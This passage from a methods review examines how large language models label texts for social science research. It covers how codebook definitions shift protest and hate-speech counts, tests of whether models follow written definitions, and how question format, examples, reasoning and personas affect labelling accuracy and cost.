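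The 600 texts therefore behaved more like 12 independent observations. When Mamaev and colleagues calculated uncertainty by batch, the 95% interval for the gap between sensitivity and floor ran from 17.8 to 59.7 points. Labelling each text in a separate request avoids this problem. A researcher who has to use batches can at least shuffle the texts, repeat some of them in a different batch and check whether whole batches share a label.

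### Five definitions of protest

The protest results show what definition sensitivity can do to a count of events. Each model labelled the same 3,249 texts under five definitions from four sources: ACLED, two editions of the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook, the Mass Mobilization Protest Data and the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive. The table gives the percentage of texts labelled INCLUDE:

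| Definition | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-National Time-Series | 9.1 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| Mass Mobilization | 11.4 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| ACLED | 29.7 | 22.4 | 54.4 |
| Crowd Counting Consortium 2024 | 61.3 | 57.6 | 70.3 |
| Crowd Counting Consortium 2021 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 72.0 |

The share of the same collection labelled as protests thus ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%. All three models ranked the definitions in the same order by this share, but the shares themselves sometimes differed between models. Under ACLED's definition, for example, Sonnet found more than twice as many protests as Qwen.

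In one text, about a dozen people gathered outside a high school to demand the resignation of a school board member. ACLED requires at least three participants, and all three models labelled the text INCLUDE under its definition. The Mass Mobilization data require at least 50, and all three models switched to EXCLUDE and cited that minimum. The narrower definition worked as intended here because the text gave the size of the crowd.

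The two editions of the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook show the effect of an ordinary revision. The 2024 edition no longer counts labour strikes or the pickets of striking workers. When the models used this edition instead of the 2021 one, the share of protests fell by 7.3 points for Gemma, 8.5 for Qwen and 1.7 for Sonnet. Almost all direct switches between INCLUDE and EXCLUDE were to EXCLUDE: 264 against 10 for Gemma, 284 against 8 for Qwen and 309 against 14 for Sonnet.

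Sonnet's protest total fell only slightly, but about a fifth of its labels changed, roughly 660 texts. About half of those changes were to or from INDETERMINATE. A net total of some 240 texts moved from INDETERMINATE to INCLUDE, which offset most of the protests that the stricter rule removed. The total can therefore stay stable even when a revision changes many individual labels. If a codebook changes halfway through a project, the earlier texts should be relabelled, because otherwise an apparent trend in protests may only reflect the revision.

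### Letting the model abstain

The models often chose INDETERMINATE, at rates that varied with the definition. For protest, the share of INDETERMINATE labels ranged from 18.6% to 63.2% for Gemma, from 10.1% to 56.4% for Qwen and from 8.6% to 41.8% for Sonnet. It was lowest under the two Crowd Counting Consortium definitions and highest under the Cross-National Time-Series or Mass Mobilization definition. A model cannot check for a minimum of 50 participants, for example, when the crowd size is missing from the report.

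How a researcher counts undecided texts can matter as much as the definition. Under the Cross-National Time-Series definition, Gemma labelled 9.1% of the texts INCLUDE and 63.2% INDETERMINATE. The share counted as being about protests is therefore 9.1% if the researcher treats every undecided text as "no" and 72.3% if they treat every one as "yes". A researcher who writes a yes/no prompt with an evidence rule or a rule for doubtful cases makes this choice before they can see how many texts it affects.

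Offering the third label is therefore useful even if the final data must be binary. The researcher can see how many texts lack the necessary facts, convert the undecided labels in either direction and report both totals. Mamaev and colleagues recommend publishing the share of undecided texts with the rule used to convert them. If the share is very high, as it was for fake news, the definition probably can't be applied to these texts, and the researcher needs longer texts or another definition.

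### Why hate speech barely moved

Hate speech had the lowest definition sensitivity of the six concepts, between 2.9% and 5.0%. But in the experiment by Casanova and colleagues, the narrow Twitter definition of hate speech changed 23.1% of labels compared with a prompt without a definition. Both studies used that definition, so it cannot explain the difference by itself.

Much of the difference between the studies comes from their texts. Mamaev and colleagues drew their 600 hate speech texts at random from a large set of online comments, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of them INCLUDE under any definition. Most of the comments were harmless by any standard, so they kept the same label whichever definition was in the prompt. If a model labels 3% of texts positive under each of two definitions, its labels can differ on at most 6% of texts. The toxicity datasets contained far more insults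 and profanity, and the label of an insult often depends on whether the definition requires an attack on someone's identity.

Mamaev and colleagues compared four definitions of hate speech with one another. The toxicity experiment also included definitions that cover profanity, sarcasm and rudeness, and it compared each definition with a prompt that gave no definition.

The choice of definition can therefore matter even when definition sensitivity in a random sample is low. Suppose a broad definition marks 30 of 1,000 comments as hateful and a narrow one marks only 10 of those 30. Definition sensitivity is 2%, because 20 of the 1,000 labels change, but those 20 are two thirds of the comments the broad definition marked as hateful. For a rare category, a more informative measure is the number of changed labels divided by the number of texts that either definition marks positive, which is 20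 out of 30 here.

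## Testing whether the model follows the written definition

A model can change its labels when the definition changes, or achieve high accuracy, without applying the definition correctly. Suppose a codebook follows CAMEO and excludes rallies in support of a candidate from "protest". Of 1,000 news reports, 40 describe such rallies, and the other 960 get the same label under the codebook as under the everyday meaning of "protest". A model that relied only on the everyday meaning could still label 96% of the reports correctly.

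A model can arrive at a correct label in several ways. It may apply the written definition, go by the category's name, copy the label of a similar example in the prompt, or use its own concept, meaning the understanding of the category it learned in training. Mishra and colleagues point out that these normally lead to the same answer, so researchers cannot tell them apart by ordinary scoring. Researchers can distinguish them by changing the prompt so that they lead to different answers.

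### Changing the codebook on purpose

| Test | Change to the prompt | What a model that follows the definition does |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the definition | Give only the category names | Makes more errors where the definition departs from everyday usage |
| Neutral codes | Replace each name with a code such as LABEL_1 and keep the definitions | Gives each text the code of the matching definition |
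| Swapped definitions | Attach each definition to another category's name | Answers with the name now attached to the matching definition |
| Odd exception | Add an exclusion that nobody would expect | Changes the label only where the exclusion applies |
| Restating the rule | Ask which label a definition belongs to, or ask for the rule in the model's own words | Gives the right label or rule |

In a codebook with two categories, PROTEST and RIOT, a researcher would run the swap by exchanging the names, so that the entry for RIOT describes a peaceful gathering. The researcher must also swap the reference labels before scoring. For a report of a peaceful march, the answer RIOT then matches the written definition, while PROTEST matches the ordinary meaning of the word.

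Most of these tests don't fully settle whether the model follows the definition. If removing the definition doesn't change the score, the model may have ignored it, or the definition may have added nothing to the category name. Neutral codes remove the name, but a phrase such as "a violent clash between groups" can still lead the model to use its usual idea of a riot, which lacks the codebook's exception for police. A model that restates a rule correctly has found it in the prompt, but may not apply it.

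### Halterman and Keith's tests

Halterman and Keith tried tests of this kind on their codebook for political violence in Pakistan, with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Some of the tests need no human labels, so a researcher can run them before paying for any. These tests check whether the model returns only permitted labels, whether it can name the category of a definition or example copied from the codebook, and whether its labels stay the same when the categories appear in a different order. Changing the order affected all four models. Three did well on everything else, but OLMo-7B did so badly that Halterman and Keith dropped it.

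They then tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by adding an odd exception to a category's entry, "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and a remark about supporting elephants to the text. The label should change only when both additions are present. A model passes if it answers correctly in all four combinations: neither addition, either one alone, and both. Both models performed poorly. They also did worse with neutral codes and swapped names than with the original codebook. The models were evidently much better at finding a definition in the prompt than at applying it.

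Dropping the definition gave a similar result. Mistral-7B scored best with the complete codebook, but without the clarifications and examples, it did better with the names alone than with names and definitions.

Individual errors suggest what the model used instead of the written definitions. It labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the definition of that category excludes education. It also labelled a demonstration as a rally when the word "rally" appeared in the report's first sentence.

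### Better scores from a richer codebook

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy with rule-following on a harder task. Given a news sentence and two actors, the model had to choose which of 15 categories described what one did to the other. The categories depend on distinctions that a keyword would miss. For example, the codebook counts an activist's hunger strike against the security forces as a threat when he announces it, a protest when he carries it out, and a concession when he ends it after negotiations.

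Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters labelled 1,033 examples. Their average macro-F1 was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for borderline cases. Every model improved at each step.

The tests of rule-following used 312 of the examples. When the researchers reversed the order of the entries in the richest codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed, while accuracy hardly moved, from 0.619 to 0.625. The table shows what happened when they changed the names:

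| Prompt | Accuracy, original names | Weighted F1, neutral codes | Weighted F1, reassigned names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Richest codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Richest codebook, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Relevant parts of the codebook only | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.191 |
| Labelled examples, no full definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

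The scores in the neutral-code column are evidence that the models can use definitions. A code such as LABEL_7 has no meaning of its own, yet scores stayed above 0.5 wherever the prompt contained definitions and fell sharply where it did not. With reassigned names, every method scored below 0.20. In one case, the altered codebook gave the name AID to the definition of a threat. The correct label for "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree" was therefore AID, but the model answered THREATEN.

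However, the prompts with reassigned names contradicted themselves. He and colleagues renamed the entries but left the original names in the general instructions, some definitions and the sample answers. Under one instruction, a protest making a request still counted as PROTEST, although the protest definition was now called MOBILIZE. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell from the low scores how much of the failure comes from familiar names and how much from the conflicting instructions.

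### The Penn State audit

Mishra and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, recorded which mapping each answer matched, not only whether it was right. They randomly rearranged the definitions ten times and had Mistral-7B label 1,000 texts from each of three datasets under each arrangement. The table gives the average percentage of texts. The random-guessing column is one divided by the number of categories.

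| Dataset | Followed the definition | Random guessing | Kept the original label | Another category | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 categories) | 10.75 | 12.5 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| Violence in Pakistan (12) | 12.87 | 8.3 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Party manifestos (49) | 3.24 | 2.0 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

Mistral-7B's labels matched the reassigned definitions about as often as random guesses would have. The definitions still affected its output. With the correct codebook, it labels roughly half of the reports from Pakistan correctly, but after the swap only 21% kept their original label. Most of the others received a label that fitted neither the definition nor the original name, so the definitions seem to have disrupted its labelling more than they guided it.

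A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, followed the definition on 24.5% of the texts about protests, 24.5% of those about Pakistan and none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label on 57.0%, 45.0% and 49.5%, respectively. These figures are less precise because they come from 200 texts per dataset and a single rearrangement.

### Fine-tuning and relabelled examples

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on human-labelled texts, is a common remedy for low accuracy. Halterman and Keith used it to raise Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82. To test whether such gains come from following the definitions better, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets and repeated the swap.

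Fine-tuning raised scores under the correct codebook in all six cases. With swapped definitions, the share of texts that kept their original label also rose in all six, by between 4.6 and 29.4 points. The share labelled according to the swapped definitions fell for both models on the protest data and rose reliably only once, by 2.0 points, for Llama on the manifestos. A likely reason is that the training data always pair the same kind of text with the same label name, so the model can reduce its errors without using the definition. A model fine-tuned on old labels is therefore likely to keep applying the old rules after the codebook is revised.

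Examples in the prompt can also outweigh the definition. For each text, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the most similar human-labelled texts and put between 8 and 20 of them into the prompt. On the Pakistan data, this raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 from 0.548 to 0.774. But a simple program that gave each text the most common label among the same retrieved texts, without using a language model, achieved 93% of that gain.

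They then changed the examples' labels while keeping the texts the same. When all the definitions had new names but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B scored between 0.021 and 0.025 against the new mapping on the three datasets. When the examples carried the new names too, it scored between 0.485 and 0.704, so if a definition changes, the examples need new labels as well. With a correct codebook, swapping the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the examples alone also reduced the score on the Pakistan data, from 0.774 to 0.455.

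### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. No published study seems to have swapped the definitions of a full codebook on those leading models, but several have run related tests on models more capable than the small open ones.

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and other models tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels at chance level. On this task, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the right definitions and an average of 0.74 when the definitions no longer matched the label names. On a hate speech dataset, its score fell from 0.42 to 0.27.

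Despite these drops, GPT-4 mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings rather than the written definitions. The scores compare its answers with the original labels, so a model that followed the mismatched definitions perfectly would have averaged about −0.2 on a balanced set with three categories, whereas GPT-4 scored 0.74. In a separate test with definitions that contradicted their labels outright, unlike the three smaller models, GPT-4 declined to answer the sentence task at all.

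The closest test on current models gives a much better result. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) used 1,244 human-written questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition determined their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also a 2026 model, followed the stated meaning on only 63.0%, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a definition.

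These results make it unsafe to assume that Mistral-7B's failures carry over to the best models, although answering a multiple-choice question about one redefined word is easier than applying a codebook with dozens of overlapping entries. Wu and Xiao also tested more realistic questions about commercial contracts, where supplying the contract's own definition corrected only about half of the errors.

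The practice of letting a model write its own definition helped little in their experiments, because such a definition mostly repeats what the model would have assumed anyway. DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly answered 69.9% of 761 questions about an invented vocabulary without a definition and 96.6% with the official one. With an explanation it had written from its own knowledge, it reached only 70.8%, correcting 86 wrong answers but changing 79 right answers to wrong ones.

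Models that grade other models' answers face a similar conflict when a rubric reverses its scale. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", kept the criteria the same, and converted the scores back to the original scale. They also repeated the original prompt, because judges do not always reproduce their own scores. On a set of summaries, gpt-5.4 matched its first score 86.2% of the time with the original rubric and 81.9% with the reversed one, a drop of about 4 percentage points. The drop was 25 points for the older gpt-4o-mini. For gpt-5.4, it was 15.5 points on different texts scored on a ten-point scale. Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, though often only slightly.

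A judge can have more trouble when the criterion itself is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model graded answers to health questions against a criterion and then against its opposite. It reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those from a Llama model.

### Comparing the model's own concept with the definition

If a model tends to fall back on its own concept, it should label better when that concept is already close to the researcher's definition. Casanova and colleagues measured the closeness and called it definition-specific familiarity. They first asked each model to explain the category, for example with "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" They then converted the explanation and the dataset's definition into lists of numbers with a sentence encoder, a program that gives texts of similar meaning similar numbers. The measure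 is the average similarity over six such encoders:

familiarity = (1/6) Σₖ sim(eₖ(model's explanation), eₖ(dataset's definition)),

where eₖ is the list of numbers from encoder k.

They calculated it for nine models on six toxicity datasets, which gives 54 model-dataset pairs. Some datasets are easier than others, so they removed the average differences between datasets before comparing familiarity with accuracy. The partial correlation (r) was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.62. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts themselves showed no positive correlation after the same adjustment.

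A correlation of 0.41 corresponds to about 17% of the variation in accuracy within datasets, so familiarity is only a rough guide to accuracy. It may not cause higher accuracy, either. A generally stronger model could both write an explanation closer to the definition and label more accurately, and the adjustment removes differences between datasets but not between models. The measure is useful mainly because it needs only the definition and a few prompts, so a researcher could use it to choose a few models for a proper test against human labels. The explanation itself may also show that a model counts all profanity as toxic when the definition does not.

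### How often a better prompt corrects an error

The same study measured how easily more information in the prompt overturns a wrong answer. The models first labelled the texts with only the category's name. The rescue rate is the share of the wrong labels that a fuller prompt then corrects:

rescue rate = P(correct with the fuller prompt | wrong with the name alone).

Prompts corrected 34.8% of errors overall, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B. The rate also depended on the model's reported confidence, at 51.8% for errors made with a confidence between 60 and 70 out of 100 and only 20.8% for those above 90. Repeated prompting did not help much. Over three turns that added examples, then the definition, and then a request to reconsider, the rate rose from 7.5% to 18.7%.

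The published counts are consistent with eight fuller prompts for every error. If so, the 34.8% includes prompts with definitions borrowed from other datasets, and the rate for only well-chosen prompts may be different. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the reference labels, and a good prompt should not make the model match a wrong label.

A prompt with a high rescue rate may not improve accuracy, because it can also turn correct labels into wrong ones. With the Twitter dataset's narrow definition of hate speech, Mistral-Small-24B had a rescue rate of 73.7%, but it also spoiled 21.0% of the correct labels. Since its accuracy with the name alone averaged 78%, those rates would correct about 162 labels in every 1,000 and spoil about 164, leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Across all nine models, adding each dataset's own definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

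### Why models accept some definitions and resist others

These results seem to contradict the previous section, in which borrowed definitions of toxicity and competing definitions of protest changed many labels. Differences between the models tested explain only part of this, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which did badly when other researchers reassigned names, were also among the models that Casanova and colleagues tested with borrowed definitions.

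A competing definition moves the boundary of a category but stays within the ordinary meaning of its name. Some people count a strike as a protest and others do not, so a model can apply either rule without contradicting the usual meaning of "protest". With a swapped definition, the model must label a threat "aid", which contradicts nearly everything it has learned about the word. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) places such instructions on a scale from natural to unnatural. For a favourable film review, the label "positive" is natural, an arbitrary code is neutral, and "negative" is unnatural. The results of He and colleagues fit this scale, as scores were similar for original names and neutral codes but collapsed for names that contradicted their definitions.

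A model that resists a swap is not always at fault. A human labeller who found threats listed under "aid" would probably suspect a printing error and ask, and neither He and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues gave people the altered codebooks for comparison. Few real codebooks contain such a mismatch. The swap shows how strongly a name influences a model's answers, but not whether the model will follow an ordinary exclusion, such as the one for supportive rallies.

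To test whether the model follows the written definition, a researcher needs texts on which the definition and the everyday meaning disagree, scored separately from the rest. In the example at the start of this section, these are the 40 rallies. If the model labels 30 of them correctly, its accuracy on them is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%, while its accuracy on all 1,000 reports could be as high as 99%. If it fails on most of them, a name that fits the definition better or a neutral code may help, since both reduce the influence of the old name. The researcher can then run the same 40 texts again to see whether the change worked.

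## Choosing the question format, examples and wording

Two prompts can contain the same definition and still produce different labels. A researcher also has to decide whether to ask one question or several, whether to request a label or a score, and whether to add examples, a request for reasoning or a persona such as "You are an experienced content moderator". Early guides gave rules for these choices. Törnberg's *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), for example, recommended including an "I don't know" option and paying attention to the order of instructions, because recent and repeated text has the most influence on a model. Later experiments comparing prompt formats found few choices that help every model on every task.

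The question format can have a large effect on the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets in 12 formats, using the same definitions. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the format.

### One overall question or two smaller ones

Hakimi and colleagues looked for hostility towards immigrants in German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. The difficulty is to separate such hostility from criticism of immigration policy. In a first pilot, people answered a single overall question and hardly agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. The researchers then split the judgement into two yes/no questions:

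1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes, calls for deportation or blame for social problems?

A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are "yes". In this format, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 on 200 comments that six people labelled and 0.43 on 950 that three people labelled. The two coefficients are close enough to compare, but splitting the question in two may not explain the whole improvement, because the later labellers had passed a qualification test. The split also showed that people agreed less on the second question (alpha 0.43 to 0.49) than on the first (0.57 to 0.59), so judging hostility was the harder part.

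The researchers next had a Llama model pick out the comments about immigration, which left 25,974 of about 278,000. GPT-5.2 labelled them once with a single question and once with the two questions. The open model Qwen3.5-122B used only the two questions, with and without its reasoning mode. The last column compares each model with people on comments about border control:

| Model | Format | Labelled hostile | Border control: model minus people |
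|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One question | 30.2% | +45.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Two questions | 21.8% | +49.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 | Two questions, with reasoning | 30.6% | +54.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 | Two questions, without reasoning | 32.0% | +62.8 points |

Splitting the question in two removed more than a quarter of GPT-5.2's positive labels. The drop was largest on topics where people often complain without attacking immigrants. With one question, the model labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition hostile, 28.7 points more than people did. With two questions, it labelled 34% hostile, only 0.7 points more than people did. Hakimi and colleagues suspect that the single question let the model treat any comment that combined immigration words with a negative tone as hostile.

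The split didn't help with border control, which all four versions heavily over-labelled. It also didn't bring Qwen3.5 down to GPT-5.2's level, but there was no one-question run for Qwen3.5, so it's unclear whether the split helped that model at all.

### Why the match with people is less exact than it looks

People labelled 21.7% of the comments in the evaluation subset hostile. GPT-5.2 found almost the same share in the whole pool with two questions, but the subset's base rate is probably higher than the pool's because the subset came from a sample chosen to include more hostile comments. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2's one-question labels to choose this sample of 5,000 comments for human labelling, and aimed for 40% to have the label "hostile", compared with 30.2% in the pool.

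The published figures allow a rough correction. People confirmed 49% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile with one question. In a sample with 40% of such comments, they contribute 19.6 of the 21.7 points. The remaining 2.1 points come from the other 60% of the sample, which means that about 3.5% of those comments are hostile. Applying both rates to the pool gives

0.302 × 0.49 + 0.698 × 0.035 ≈ 0.17.

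This assumes that the evaluation subset had the same mix as the full sample. If it did, GPT-5.2 over-labelled by about 13 points with one question and 5 points with two. Splitting the question was still a clear improvement, and the fall from 30.2% to 21.8% doesn't depend on the sampling, because both runs covered the same comments.

### Costs and trained classifiers

Human labelling cost $416 for 5,000 comments. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, after a first filtering step that cost about $6. These figures don't include designing the instructions.

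Hakimi and colleagues used the labels to train four small language models as classifiers, and tested them on comments with human majority labels. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten training runs:

| Source of training labels | Number of labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 3,800 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
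| GPT-5.2, two questions | 24,774 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, with reasoning | 24,774 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

The same number of labels from GPT-5.2 or from people was about equally useful for training classifiers, except for ModernGBERT. GPT-5.2's main advantage was that it could label far more comments for less money. Active learning, in which people label only the comments that a classifier selects as most informative, was not reliably better than choosing comments at random.

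The question format mattered most when there were few labels. With 3,800 labels, classifiers trained on the two-question version of GPT-5.2 scored 0.018 to 0.050 higher than those trained on the one-question version. With the full set, their scores differed by no more than 0.021. Splitting the question is therefore more useful for counting hostile comments than for training a classifier on a large set of labels.

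The classifiers also inherited the direction of their teachers' errors. Those trained on human labels made 2.1 false positives for every false negative on average, about the same as those trained on GPT-5.2's two-question labels. The ratio was 3.2 with Qwen3.5's labels. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors were made with confidence above 0.90, compared with 11% to 30% for GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5. A moderation team that reviews only low-confidence cases would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

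### Several labels or several texts in one request

Splitting a judgement into parts is different from asking for two separate labels in one request. Reiter and colleagues asked for offensive language and hate speech either together or separately. They also varied whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The table gives the average change in the share of positive labels over the seven models:

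| Change of format | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels in one request, offensive language first | +2.7 points | +2.3 points |
| Both labels in one request, hate speech first | +1.1 points | −0.7 points |
| Six tweets per request instead of one | −5.9 points | +1.8 points |
| Confidence score requested | +2.3 points | −1.0 points |

These averages combine opposite effects. Batches of six raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so researchers can't apply one model's correction to another. Even asking for a confidence score changed the labels.

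Repeating the same prompt does not reveal this problem. When Reiter and colleagues ran a model three times in the same format, the median kappa was 0.91 between runs, compared with 0.76 between formats. The margin of error for the hate speech estimate is ±1.7 percentage points from sampling error alone, ±11.4 points with the variation between runs and formats included, and ±17.7 points with the variation between models added. The seven models include some old and small ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher choosing among current leading models may see less variation.

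### Labels, scores and explanations

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Prompt?*, tested four choices: whether to include definitions, whether to ask for a label or numerical scores, whether to ask for an explanation, and whether to shorten the prompt. The earlier version of their study, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), gives detailed results for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Falcon-7B. Crossing the four choices produced 16 prompts per task, or eight for sentiment, which had no definitions. The models made 362,928 annotations in total. This is GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent, averaged over the other choices:

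| Choice | Toxicity | Sentiment | Stance on a rumour | News frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With definitions / without | 73.1 / 69.5 | – | 61.5 / 61.8 | 67.8 / 53.2 |
| Label / numerical scores | 74.0 / 68.6 | 46.4 / 35.9 | 69.9 / 53.4 | 67.5 / 53.3 |
| With explanation / without | 71.2 / 71.3 | 36.2 / 46.1 | 63.7 / 59.6 | 54.9 / 67.0 |
| Full prompt / shortened | 73.4 / 69.2 | 39.5 / 43.0 | 63.4 / 60.0 | 63.6 / 58.1 |

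Definitions helped most with news frames, where a name such as "public opinion" is vague. Numerical scores were worse on all four tasks. The prompt asked for a probability for each label, and models sometimes gave every label the same value or returned numbers that didn't add up to 1. Scores let a researcher move the cutoff later, but these results are a reason to check them against plain labels first.

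Most surprisingly, asking GPT-3.5 for an explanation raised the share of film reviews it labelled neutral from 19.7% to 54.4%. Crowd workers had labelled 17.6% neutral. A researcher who asked for explanations only to make the labels easier to check would have reported very different public sentiment.

These models are several generations old, and some of their results were poor. For comparison, labelling every comment non-toxic would have been right 83% of the time. In the published version, which added GPT-4o, asking for scores still lowered accuracy and asking for explanations could still shift the labels.

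### How much of a human codebook to include

Newer models make better use of long instructions. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, took three codebooks from experimental economics and varied how much of each went into the prompt. One codebook identifies promises in chat messages between players. The other two, for a voting game and a coordination game, grade how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows, a technical idea that its name does not explain. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy in percent:

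| Content of the prompt | Promises | Reasoning, voting game | Reasoning, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line description of the categories | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One line plus the codebook's examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook text, no examples | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook text and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

For promises, which most readers recognise without training, the codebook's 21 examples helped a lot but its text added almost nothing. For strategic reasoning, the text added more than 30 points. Examples could replace the text in the voting game, where the codebook supplied 13, but not in the coordination games, where it supplied only five for six categories. Examples and definitions seem to be partly interchangeable.

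The full codebook with examples also worked reasonably well in the other three models, although their accuracy varied more, from 68% to 87%. The paper's headline range of 82% to 88% is for GPT-5.4 only. Smaller models sometimes did better with less background. GPT-5.4 did about as well with the original codebook, which included payment details and software instructions, as with a cleaned-up version, so rewriting a good codebook for such a model may not be worth the effort.

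Layout mattered little once the codebook was in the prompt. One of 12 comparisons between layouts for GPT-5.4 showed a significant effect, which was negative. A sentence naming the setting, such as a public goods game, improved accuracy by about 3 points in some cases. With the full codebook, a persona alone made no significant difference in any of the four models. With only a one-line description, the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, was more sensitive to layout, but no layout was consistently better.

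Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge that their material is a best case. Players in an experiment write short messages about known rules, and the codebooks draw on formal theory. The test also left out every message on which the two human annotators disagreed. The annotators' alpha on the promise task was only 0.48, so the excluded messages were probably the hardest. The results support giving a capable model the full codebook, but on sarcastic tweets, for example, accuracy may be lower and layout may matter more.

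### Examples, reasoning and personas

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested whether common advice holds across models and tasks in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*. They ran six open models with 20 to 72 billion parameters on four political science tasks: approval of a proposal in EU Council debates, the tone of economic news, the topic of speeches in New Zealand's parliament, and whether European Parliament speeches present the effects of climate change as near or distant.

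A different model was best on each task, and the averages of the best and worst models differed by more than 0.15 in macro-F1. GPT OSS, the smallest of the six, tied with Qwen 3 for the best average. Larger versions of the same model were not always better either. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had the highest average of the DeepSeek R1 versions, probably because DeepSeek built the smaller ones on different base models, which you can't tell from their names.

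Adding the codebook's examples raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 but lowered GPT OSS's by 0.04 and Qwen 3's by 0.03, although these two had been the strongest without examples. The persona (an expert political scientist and annotator) and a request for step-by-step reasoning had average effects close to zero. Some individual effects were very large:

| Model | Task | Change to the prompt | F1 before | F1 after |
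|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Climate distance | Examples added | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | Climate distance | Persona added | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 | Climate distance | Step-by-step reasoning requested | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Economic news | Step-by-step reasoning requested | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Part of the variation on the climate task may be due to chance, because only about 112 of its 1,037 sentences mention environmental effects, and the final judgement of near or distant applies to roughly 45. McLaren and colleagues also tested only one persona and one wording of the reasoning request, so other versions might give different results.

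A model writes its output in order, so its reasoning can inform a label only if it comes before the label. Reasoning still cannot supply a rule that the prompt omits. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments, turning on GPT-5.4's reasoning with a one-line prompt raised accuracy by 9.5 points for promises and 19.7 for the coordination games, but lowered it by 11.5 for the voting game. With the full codebook, reasoning made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy on any of the three tasks, though it still raised some smaller models' accuracy on the promise task by 6.5 to 9.4 points.

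The two studies disagree more about examples. Çelebi and Penczynski found large gains where examples conveyed something the definitions lacked, while McLaren and colleagues found that examples sometimes hurt performance. Both used fixed examples from the codebook rather than retrieved examples, which can outweigh a definition. Examples seem worth testing, especially when the definitions are short, but probably shouldn't be a default.

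### Are people as sensitive as models?

Survey researchers have long known that the wording and order of questions affect people's answers. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares how people and five open models respond to the same changes in instructions. The human study covered two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and identifying an emotion. Each task had a basic prompt and nine variants, which changed details such as the order of the labels, their names, the spelling or the definitions. Ten people labelled each text under each prompt, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The models answered each prompt 100 times per text.

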